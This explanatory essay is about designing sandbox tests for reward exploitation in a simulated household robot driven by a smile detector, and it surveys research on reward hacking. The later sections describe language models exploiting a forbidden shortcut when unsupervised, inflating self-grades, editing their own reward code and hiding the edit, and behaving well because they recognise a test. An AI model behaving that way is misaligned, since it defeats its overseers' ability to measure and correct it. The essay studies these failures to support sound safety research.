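During training, the classifier's output should match the person's mood. Every smile the robot sees comes from a person who has just become happier, and every such person faces the camera. The experimenter can confirm the match by comparing the classifier's output with the true score in each round. A robot trained this way has never received a reward for a decoy, so if it later prefers one, the preference must come from its planning or from what it learned to value in real smiles.

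The robot also carries two photographs and has a separate action for holding up each one. In training, the photographs show landscapes, dogs or expressionless faces, and the robot receives a label describing each picture. None of these pictures triggers the classifier. The robot's world model can learn that holding up a photograph brings the picture into view.

The experimenter then saves the trained robot and uses a fresh copy for each test. Meeting a decoy can change what a robot values, so reusing one robot would carry the effects of each test into the next.

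### Easy decoys and hard ones

The experimenter now adds a photograph of a smiling face and varies how many moves the agent needs to reach it and hold it up.

| Where the photograph is | Moves | Reward minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| In the robot's path | 1 | 0.95 |
| In a drawer across the room | 4 | 0.80 |
| In a locked cabinet, with the key on a hook | 7 | 0.65 |
| In a shed behind two locked doors | 12 | 0.40 |
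| (No photograph: bring tea) | 8 | 0.60 |

A robot that collected as much reward as possible would use any of these photographs except the one in the shed.

Suppose a weak robot leaves the cabinet alone and brings tea. It may do this because it prefers to please people, or because it can't plan seven moves ahead. Its behaviour fits both explanations, but they lead to opposite predictions about a better planner with the same drive.

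### Giving the robot a ready-made exploit

The experimenter can separate the two explanations by giving the robot an exploit that requires no planning. One of the photographs the robot already carries now shows a smiling face, and the robot can hold it up with a single action. If the robot still brings tea, poor planning can't be the reason. Leike and colleagues' bucket and Metoyer's reset action were also ready-made exploits that the agent didn't have to invent.

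The experimenter can make an exploit like this less rewarding by having the robot wait a set number of moves before the picture appears, at the usual penalty of 0.05 per move. If getting the picture takes twelve moves in total, the penalty is the same as for a trip to the shed, but the robot doesn't have to find any keys. If the pictures in training had similar waits stated on their labels, the robot can predict the penalty before it first uses the decoy.

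A robot can easily take a single action by accident, so it may appear to exploit its drive in this test even if it doesn't prefer the decoy. The controls have to account for such accidents.

### The controls

The simplest control has no decoy. Both photographs show neutral faces, and the experimenter counts how often the robot still holds them up. In one of Metoyer's settings, agents pressed the reset button on 9.6 per cent of steps when it worked and on 8.1 per cent when it did nothing. The first figure alone would greatly overstate the evidence for exploitation.

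Another control gives the robot a smiling photograph and a neutral one, with the same wait for each. If only handling photographs attracts the robot, it will hold up both about equally often. If it holds up the smiling one more often, the cause must be the smile or the reward that comes with it. The test should swap which action holds up which photograph in half the copies, in case training left the robot with a habit of using one action.

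The experimenter should also train some robots on a task reward alone, by turning off the smile drive and paying 1 whenever a cup of tea reaches the person's table. This shows whether the learning program can master the errand at all. (The tea reward is not the true score, because the person may not want tea.)

Finally, the house is small enough for a program to calculate the best possible policy, which shows whether exploitation maximises reward. If it does and the robot exploits, the reward function explains the result and the drive needs changing. If it does and the robot still brings tea, the robot is following something other than its reward, perhaps its learned values. If exploitation doesn't maximise reward and the robot does it anyway, as when a robot walks to the shed, the cause may be the learning algorithm. Metoyer drew that conclusion from a similar calculation.

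### What to measure

The decoy rate is the number of times the robot holds up the smiling photograph, divided by the number of moves. Subtracting the rate for the neutral photograph leaves the part that the smile accounts for:

preference = (smiling photographs − neutral photographs) / moves

The gap between the detector's output and the true score measures the harm more directly. If the robot brings tea in 70 of 100 rounds and holds up the photograph in the other 30, the classifier's average output is 1.00, the average true score is 0.70, and the gap is 0.30. The gap also reveals exploits that nobody thought of. But a robot that stands still for 20 moves scores 0 on both measures, which leaves a gap of 0, so the experimenter must report the true score as well.

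To find out how much effort the robot will spend on a decoy, the experimenter raises the wait until the robot switches to tea. For a robot whose value function is a weighted sum of "person pleased" and "smile visible", the highest price has a simple meaning. The two options score

photograph: weight on smile − price

tea: weight on smile + weight on person pleased − 0.40

The weight on smiles cancels out, so the robot is indifferent when

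price = 0.40 − weight on person pleased

If the robot accepts a price of 0.15 but refuses 0.20, its weight on "person pleased" must be between 0.20 and 0.25. A reward planner gives no separate weight to pleasing people, so it would pay up to 0.40. If the robot refuses even the lowest price, 0.05, the experimenter can move the kitchen further away. If the tea is twelve moves away, a robot with a weight of 0.5 would pay up to 0.10 for the photograph.

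Real networks don't contain two separate weights, but an experimenter can still measure the most reward a robot will give up to please someone instead of firing its detector. The experimenter should freeze the robot's learning during this measurement, because each photograph the robot uses could change the result.

The last measure doesn't require the robot to act. The experimenter runs the plan "hold up the smiling photograph" through the robot's world model and records the reward that the model predicts and the score that the robot gives the plan. Recording both helps because a low score can have more than one cause.

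| Predicted reward | Plan's score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The robot has not understood that the photograph fires the classifier |
| High | Low | It understands this and still prefers tea |
| High | High | It will use the photograph as soon as it can |
| Low | High | It has come to value the sight of a smile, with or without reward |

The top row is a likely result here, because no photograph earned a reward in training and the world model may predict that none ever will. The robot would then pass the test only because it hadn't learned that a photograph can earn a reward. A network's score may also be unreliable for a plan unlike any the robot has tried. Testers should therefore give a copy of the robot the chance to carry out the plan.

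After these measurements, the experimenter turns learning back on and watches for a change. When the robot with two equal weights alternated between photographs and people, its preference changed only after six of each, so a test that stopped after three of each would have missed the change.

### Finding where exploitation begins

An agent given a ready-made exploit doesn't have to plan how to find one, so that planning ability can then be studied separately. *AI Risk Demos* describes how to do this, starting from a toy world that AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. Six movable blocks stand on a five-by-seven grid. The agent has some chance of a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and the designer wants it to push in exactly one. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the run when a block has gone in. But the agent can park a block in front of the camera and then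 push in several others, which raises its chance of a reward.

A deep Q-network, which has no world model, gradually learned this trick after perhaps 100,000 trials. Someone watching such a slow learner might conclude that there would always be time to step in, so *AI Risk Demos* suggests replacing it with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out many sequences of moves in a model and concentrates on the promising ones. Such a planner can find the trick without ever acting it out, so there may be no early attempts to notice.

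The experimenter can then vary the amount of search. *AI Risk Demos* gives the hypothetical example of a planner that usually finds the good strategy when it runs 1,000 simulations per decision, but usually finds the bad one when it runs 10,000. The experimenter can also vary the quality of the planner's model. In another of these worlds, a simulated human stops the agent after one block, and the agent can prevent this by squashing the human. A planner whose model leaves out the human's role in ending the run has no reason to squash the human, so it seems safe and useful until someone gives it a better model.

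The same method works in the simulated house. The experimenter changes only how many moves a trained robot looks ahead, leaving its drive and value function fixed. Suppose the robot is a mixed planner, which uses predicted reward for those moves and the value function after them. Suppose also that its value function has learned only about tea. If the world model correctly predicts how the classifier responds to photographs, the robot will start using the drawer when it looks four moves ahead and the cabinet when it looks seven. At six moves it can't see the reward in the cabinet, so it brings tea. At seven it compares 0.65 with 0.60 and goes for the key. It never goes to the shed, however far ahead it looks.

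With a worse world model, the robot may bring tea at every depth. This happens if the model leaves out photographs or predicts that they won't fire the classifier. The experimenter can supply a perfect model by letting the robot plan with the simulator's own code. Learned models tend to become less accurate the further ahead they predict, so it's worth running every depth with both the learned model and the perfect one.

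If exploitation begins at the depth where each photograph comes within reach, the robot is choosing by predicted reward, and it behaved well until then because it wasn't looking far enough ahead. If it brings tea at every depth even with the perfect model, it is probably choosing by its learned values. The experimenter should then focus on how much it will give up to keep bringing tea and whether its values change with experience.

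### How many robots to train

Chance affects what each robot learns, so the experimenter trains many robots from different random starting points, called seeds. Before looking at any results, the experimenter decides what counts as an exploiter. For example, a robot might count as one if it chooses the smiling photograph over tea in more than half of its rounds, with random exploration switched off.

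Suppose none of 20 robots is an exploiter. If a fraction p of all robots trained this way would become exploiters, the chance of seeing none among n robots is (1 − p)^n. A standard 95 per cent interval, the kind that Metoyer reports, takes as its upper limit the value of p that makes this chance 2.5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.025

For n = 20, this gives p = 0.168, so the result is compatible with a design that produces an exploiter about one time in six.

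| Seeds, all clean | Upper limit on the share of exploiters |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17% |
| 60 | 6% |
| 72 | just under 5% |
| 368 | just under 1% |

The formula uses 2.5 per cent because a 95 per cent interval leaves half of the remaining 5 per cent at each end. An experimenter who cares only about the upper limit could put all 5 per cent at that end. The limit for 20 clean seeds would then be 14 per cent. Getting it below 5 per cent would take 59 clean seeds, and getting it below 1 per cent would take 299. The experimenter should choose between the two methods in advance.

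Small samples can easily miss a real problem. If one robot in ten would become an exploiter, 20 seeds will show no exploiters about 12 per cent of the time. Finding one exploiter in 72 instead of none also raises the upper limit on the exploitation rate substantially, from 5 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

Running each robot for more rounds doesn't reduce these limits. A thousand rounds with one robot show precisely how that robot behaves, but it is still only one sample from the training process. Copying a trained robot doesn't add seeds either, but it lets the experimenter test every decoy on the same 368 robots instead of training 368 more for each decoy.

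### Results that are easy to misread

Counting decoys per round can make a robot that has learned nothing look like an exploiter. In the control with two neutral photographs, a robot that chooses at random among eight actions will hold up each photograph about 2.5 times in a round of 20 moves. A robot that has learned to bring tea finishes in eight moves, so it has little time for photographs. A rule that labelled any robot with more than one photograph per round an exploiter would therefore measure how long the rounds lasted.

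Metoyer made this mistake with farming. The first rule counted any agent with more than five repeats per episode as a farmer, which included all ten agents in a control where repeats earned nothing. Those agents were only filling time until the episode ended. Measuring repeats per move reduces the problem, and so does Metoyer's later rule, which first sets aside the agents that have learned the task.

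Random choices can also look like preference. With the smiling photograph available for a single move, a robot that acts at random will hold it up in 93 per cent of rounds, since

1 − (7/8)^20 = 0.93

It will almost never make the eight correct moves needed for tea. Even a well-trained robot that explores on one move in twenty will end about 5 per cent of its tea trips with the photograph by accident. Turning off exploration during the test prevents these accidents. If the program can't run without exploration, the number of accidents to expect can be estimated by counting the trips that end with the neutral photograph.

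The third mistake is to draw conclusions from a learner that failed at everything. A robot stuck in a corner uses no decoys and has no gap between detector and true score, so it looks safe on those two measures. An experimenter can also blame the exploit for a failure that would have happened without it. With one training option turned off, none of Metoyer's 20 agents with the reset solved DoorKey, but neither did any of the 20 that had only the task reward. The difference between the groups was still significant on one statistical test, although average success during training was 2.2 per cent in one and 2.5 per cent in the other. Metoyer rightly excluded that test as evidence.

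### Proposals for testing brain-like AGI

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AGI, proposes much larger sandbox tests in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). Developers would raise brain-like agents in simulated worlds, or "simboxes", to find out which designs make them altruistic. The tests would mainly evaluate designs, not individual agents. Once a design passed, developers would use it to train a new agent for use outside the simulation. Cannell estimates that this could add as little as one training run to the many that developers need anyway.

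Much of the proposal aims to keep the agents' motives easy to interpret. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness might be kind for the reward, so Cannell wants the simulated worlds to have religions and philosophies in which no god judges altruism. He also wants the agents not to know about computers or simulations, and he replaces technology with magic. Mastering magic would be an intellectual puzzle, and spells could correspond to nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. That would put great power within reach of agents that could not have invented the real technologies, much as a ready-made exploit does. A spell that made everyone smile would be a natural test of a smile drive.

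Byrnes thinks simbox testing is an excellent idea, and in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022) he argues that researchers should start building the software now and work out exactly which tests to run. But he is much less optimistic than Cannell that developers could both contain the agents and make them safe through repeated trials. He would use the tests as extra protection, alongside other reasons to expect the system to be safe.

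Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about how much theory should come before testing. Byrnes wants developers to have a theory of why a design should be safe and to use the sandbox to check that theory. He is wary of trying designs until one passes, because a simulated world differs from the real one in many ways, and someone without a theory doesn't know which differences matter. Cannell replies that starting from theory may be ideal, but that tinkering drove most of the progress in deep learning. Byrnes regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum and thinks Cannell's plan contains more theory than Cannell admits.

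Designers could use the test in the simulated house to tinker or to check a theory. A tinkerer would adjust the smile drive until the robots stopped using photographs. Someone checking a theory would first predict the depth at which exploitation begins, the most the robot will give up for it, and the number of rounds before the robot's preference changes. If the robot behaved well but these predictions failed, the designers would learn that they don't know why it behaves well. Byrnes seems right that a passed test is worth more when it also checks a theory, though tinkering might be a quicker way to find which theories deserve checking.

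Progress so far has been modest. The group aintelope set out in 2022 to build agents on Byrnes's framework. *Brain-like AGI project aintelope* reports a toy world, a simple reinforcement-learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts. *aintelope project update* reports further work on learning and simulation in 2023. Two members, Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö, have since proposed grid-world benchmarks for bounded drives like hunger, and Metoyer cites these benchmarks. But the group appears not to have published any results on whether an agent exploits a social drive.

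Progress may be slow partly because few people work on reward functions. Byrnes remarks in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it.

Secrecy may be another. A sandbox for brain-like AGI needs brain-like agents, and publishing a good one also helps people who want to build AGI without testing it. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, Byrnes gives research on human social instincts five stars out of five but gives minus five to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms, because he wants people to learn how to use brain-like AGI safely long before anyone can build it. The aintelope group has kept its code private and written a policy on hazardous information. That caution is understandable, but it prevents outsiders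 from repeating the group's experiments. A test of the smile drive could avoid most of the problem by using a standard published planner.

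## Does a clean sandbox result say anything about a far more capable agent?

Suppose the smile drive passes every test in the simulated house, and its designers want to put it in an agent that can plan for months, write software and predict people's reactions far better than the household robot. The clean result is evidence about that agent only if a bad drive would probably have failed the tests.

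Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this. Call a drive safe if the far more capable agent would not exploit it. Suppose that half of the drives under consideration are safe, and that safe drives pass 95 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

chance that a drive is safe after a pass = 0.95 / (0.95 + pass rate of unsafe drives)

| Pass rate of unsafe drives | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a failure |
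|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |

If unsafe drives pass nine times in ten, a pass barely changes the designers' estimate of whether the drives are safe. In both rows a failure changes the estimate more than a pass does, which is a good reason to run cheap tests early. The dispute over whether sandbox results transfer to more capable agents is largely about how often unsafe drives pass.

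### Exploits that no sandbox contains

Unsafe drives will often pass a sandbox test if the small agent can't reach the exploit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent rewarded for developing widely used software, which might earn more reward by designing addictive interfaces or biasing the measures of user feedback. The simulated house has no software market, and its one simulated person has no habits to exploit. The experimenter can supply a ready-made exploit so that the robot doesn't have to plan one, but the experimenter has to think of it first.

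That can be hard even for a simple detector. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes writes that the human brainstem may have an innate face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. He also suspects that people innately like certain landscapes because of some simple function of what they see. Cannell attributes such tastes to curiosity, but if Byrnes is right, some abstract paintings should trigger the function too, though he has no idea which ones. Designers can at least test an artificial detector on millions of images, but someone testing a smile detector in 1980 could not have included images made with the phone filters that now put a smile on any face.

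The agent's understanding of the world will also change. Cannell's simulated worlds have religions, so an agent might lose its faith there, and its designers could see whether its values survived. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes quotes the computer engineer Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that losing faith in God is a mild change of worldview at most. The former believer still thinks the world contains other people. A description of the world as microscopic particles is much less familiar, and it's less clear what someone who cares about people should care about in it.

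Cannell's answer is to test in many different worlds. His simbox essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, calls for tests that capture the essence of the real problem and the range of forms it takes. An agent that learns to care about many kinds of simulated creature may then care about people too. Variety probably helps most with decoys that resemble each other. A robot that ignores photographs, dolls and masks is likely to ignore a hologram too, but that gives little reason to expect it to reject a drug that makes people smile.

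### The same learning rule with more concepts

Small and large agents can use the same rule to assign credit for reward. If that rule causes exploitation, watching it in a small agent should show what it will do in a large one. This is probably the best theoretical argument for transfer, but the household robot shows where it can fail.

That robot split the credit equally between "person pleased" and "smile visible", which always occurred together, and so preferred tea to a photograph by 0.60 to 0.45. Suppose a more capable robot has one extra concept, "classifier fires", which also occurred every time. The same rule now divides the credit three ways, and each concept gets a weight of one third. If the robot knows that photographs fire the classifier, its plans score

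pleasing the person: 1 − 0.40 = 0.60

photograph: 2/3 − 0.05 = 0.62

The more capable robot has the same drive, rule and rewards as the small robot that made tea, but it prefers the photograph before it has tried one.

An extra concept can also make a robot safer. If the extra concept had been "person grateful", the photograph would have matched only one concept in three and scored 0.28. The experimenter therefore needs to know both how the larger agent learns and which concepts it will have when it learns from its rewards. Giving small robots extra concepts one at a time would at least show which kinds matter.

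### Larger networks and flawed rewards

Experiments can partly show how exploitation changes with capability, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators, covering road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and evaluated them with a true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000.

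| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | no | no |
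| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | no | no |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | no | no |
| Blood sugar | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | yes | no |

Results from a small agent can mislead a tester, as the reward for average speed shows. Small networks learned to merge cars from a ramp onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This left their passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room. Anyone who tested only the small networks would have seen traffic flowing well.

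In most cases the flawed reward and the true reward were strongly correlated, and agents exploited the difference anyway. A smile detector that agrees with the true score in every round of a small test could fail the same way.

These results don't show that capability always makes exploitation worse. In the Riverraid game with the shooting penalty, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane frozen and safe at the start. The epidemic result also depends on what the experimenters valued. The larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both illness and restrictions low on average. It scored badly because the public might object to restrictions before many people were visibly ill, but some governments would accept that risk.

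The kind of capability matters too. Pan and colleagues list the reward that underpenalised jerky movement as harmless, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the agent's true reward rose and then fell. In a traffic simulation, giving agents finer control over acceleration barely changed the flawed reward but lowered the true one. An experimenter who varies only how far the household robot looks ahead could miss changes like these. But these simulated agents did not plan with a learned world model, so the results can't show where a planner's behaviour would change.

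### Language models in the gridworlds

Later evidence from language models is mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on text versions of four of the safety gridworlds. Before this training, all four models scored near the minimum in every world, and their observed rewards showed no gap of the kind that exploitation produces. A tester who stopped there would have missed the gap that appeared once the models had learned to earn reward.

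It appeared, for example, in the world where an agent can take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is away. The two smallest models ended with true scores near zero and much higher observed rewards. The larger ones did better on both measures:

| Model size | Observed reward | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | about 25 | about 10 | about 15 |
| 14 billion parameters | about 40 | about 25 | about 15 |

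The paper describes the gap as narrower at 14 billion parameters, but its rounded figures give the same gap for both models. The true score rose with model size, unlike in the five bad cases from the simulators. The comparison is weak because the figures for the 7-billion model come from only two of three runs (the third stalled), and the run with the largest model ended before its scores had settled.

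In the boat race, the two larger models learned to step back and forth on one arrow, earning about 22 with a true score near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model without this extra training, sailed proper laps and earned about 24. If those figures can be compared directly, even a very good optimiser would gain little reward by choosing laps instead.

Small models can also fail where a better learner would succeed. In a world where the agent must cross an island safely, the models with up to 7 billion parameters headed for the water, which ended the episode, because failing quickly was penalized less than wandering for a long time. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal and scored close to the maximum. As in Metoyer's puzzles, a tester who blamed the reward function would have been wrong, because the smaller models had failed to learn.

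Clean scores can be just as misleading. Another world tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent true score there, but its written reasoning showed it mistook the tile for an object to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded it had picked up the object. The score is not evidence of how a model that understood off-switches would behave.

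### Models with an exploit already in reach

A ready-made exploit removes the need to discover anything, so what a small agent does with one may be better evidence about a large agent. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, show why in a short proof. Suppose manipulating the reward always earns the maximum of 1 per step, while honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. With future rewards discounted by γ, the two choices are worth

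manipulating at every step: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

working honestly once, then doing whatever earns most: at most r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's size, so a more capable reward planner would have the same reason to manipulate. Better work could raise r and shrink the difference, but can't eliminate it while r stays below 1. The proof assumes that the exploit remains available, and it doesn't cover a value planner, which may not choose by predicted reward.

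To test this, Africa and Ting trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews, do simple sums and write one-sentence summaries of news stories. In one condition, a model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it did not grade itself. Training lasted 500 rounds.

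The self-graded Llama model soon earned about 0.95 for its summaries, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 in the condition without self-grades. On summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The rest may not all be overconfidence, because the accuracy measure counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

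This is close to wireheading in the narrow sense, since the model chooses the number that becomes its reward. But the conflict is milder than the one in the proof, because a model can answer well and still give itself full marks. The Mistral model did something like this on sums, with an accuracy of 0.75 and inflated grades. Africa and Ting don't claim to know what larger models would do, but suggest that these models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly.

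Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), which summarises experiments by Carson Denison and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether exploitation spreads from easy cases to hard ones. The researchers trained a language model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering users about their politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to a version of its own reward code, which they had never trained it to tamper with.

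The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in seven of those. A model not trained to cheat never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. Exploiting easy opportunities therefore made the harder exploit more likely, which is a reason to take a bad sandbox result seriously.

The same experiment gives less reason to trust clean results. When the researchers retrained the model not to flatter, it tampered much less often but didn't stop. A test for flattery alone would have missed the remaining risk, and a short test for tampering probably would have too. Even at the rate before retraining, 100 trials would show no tampering about 87 per cent of the time, and 1,000 trials about 25 per cent of the time. Anthropic stresses that the setup was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private place to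 plan.

### Agents that know they are in a test

A capable agent may leave a decoy alone because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over one OpenAI training run. Researchers can count only the cases they detect, so the true rate could be higher. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to focus mainly on how their scorer worked.

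The small robot has no concept of a test, so none of this affects it. But ready-made exploits become less useful as tests when developers put a more capable version in the simulated house. An agent that understands people might wonder why somebody had left a smiling photograph within easy reach, and avoid it there even if it would use one elsewhere. It would have to care about what happens after the test to do this, since an agent that wants only the next smile would still take the photograph.

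Awareness of its situation can also lead an agent to exploit its reward. Anthropic told its model about the training because a model that doesn't know it is in training wouldn't consider tampering with its reward. An agent that doesn't understand its situation may therefore look safer than it would if it did.

Hiding information can also make a failure harder to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao worried that language models might recognise the gridworlds from their training text, so they gave the models only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. When they told one model that the aim of the boat race was to complete laps, its average true score rose from −9 to 22. Part of its original failure came from not knowing the task, even though a better model had worked it out unaided.

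### How far the language-model results apply to drives

Before anyone rewards a language model, it learns from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about cheating, rewards and the arguments against both. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* suggests that this reading gives the model a range of possible behaviours, and that reinforcement learning selects among them. An agent with innate drives would have to form its values and discover its exploits through experience. It might find fewer exploits at first, but it also wouldn't have read why people object to cheating.

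The experiments with language models used rewards during training and then measured what the trained models did. But Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to keep learning, and its drives to keep producing rewards as it meets new decoys. He considers aligning such an agent a different and much harder problem than aligning today's language models.

The rates from these experiments, such as one in 730, therefore have little bearing on a smile drive. The comparisons between conditions are more useful. Connecting a self-grade to the reward inflated the grade, and practice at easy cheating led to worse cheating. Both effects could happen in an agent with drives, but that would need a direct test.

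### Which findings to trust

A sandbox failure is most informative when the best possible policy also exploits the drive. If the exploit still exists outside the sandbox, a better reward planner will have the same reason to use it. Designers can learn this from a small robot on an ordinary computer. A failure that the best policy avoids deserves less weight, because a better learner might avoid it too.

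A clean result deserves some weight if the robot correctly predicted that a ready-made exploit would bring reward and still declined it, across many seeds and after further learning. Such a result is evidence about the robot's values as well as its skill, and it applies to agents with similar concepts that face the decoys in the test or others like them. A clean result deserves almost no weight if the robot didn't understand the exploit or was too weak to do anything well.

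Designers should also prefer a series of tests to a single one. If the robot keeps declining to exploit its detectors as they increase its planning depth, training time and range of concepts, that supports building a slightly more capable version and testing it again. It doesn't support moving straight to a vastly more capable one, because larger networks in the traffic simulator changed their behaviour with little warning. Designers can also limit the agent they deploy, so that it differs less from the one they tested. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers on limiting how hard an agent optimises a flawed objective.

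This step-by-step approach works less well once the agent can recognise the sandbox. Good behaviour could then mean that the agent has good values or that it is waiting for the test to end, and the true score would be the same either way. The designers would need other evidence of what the agent values, such as a reliable reading of how it scores its plans.
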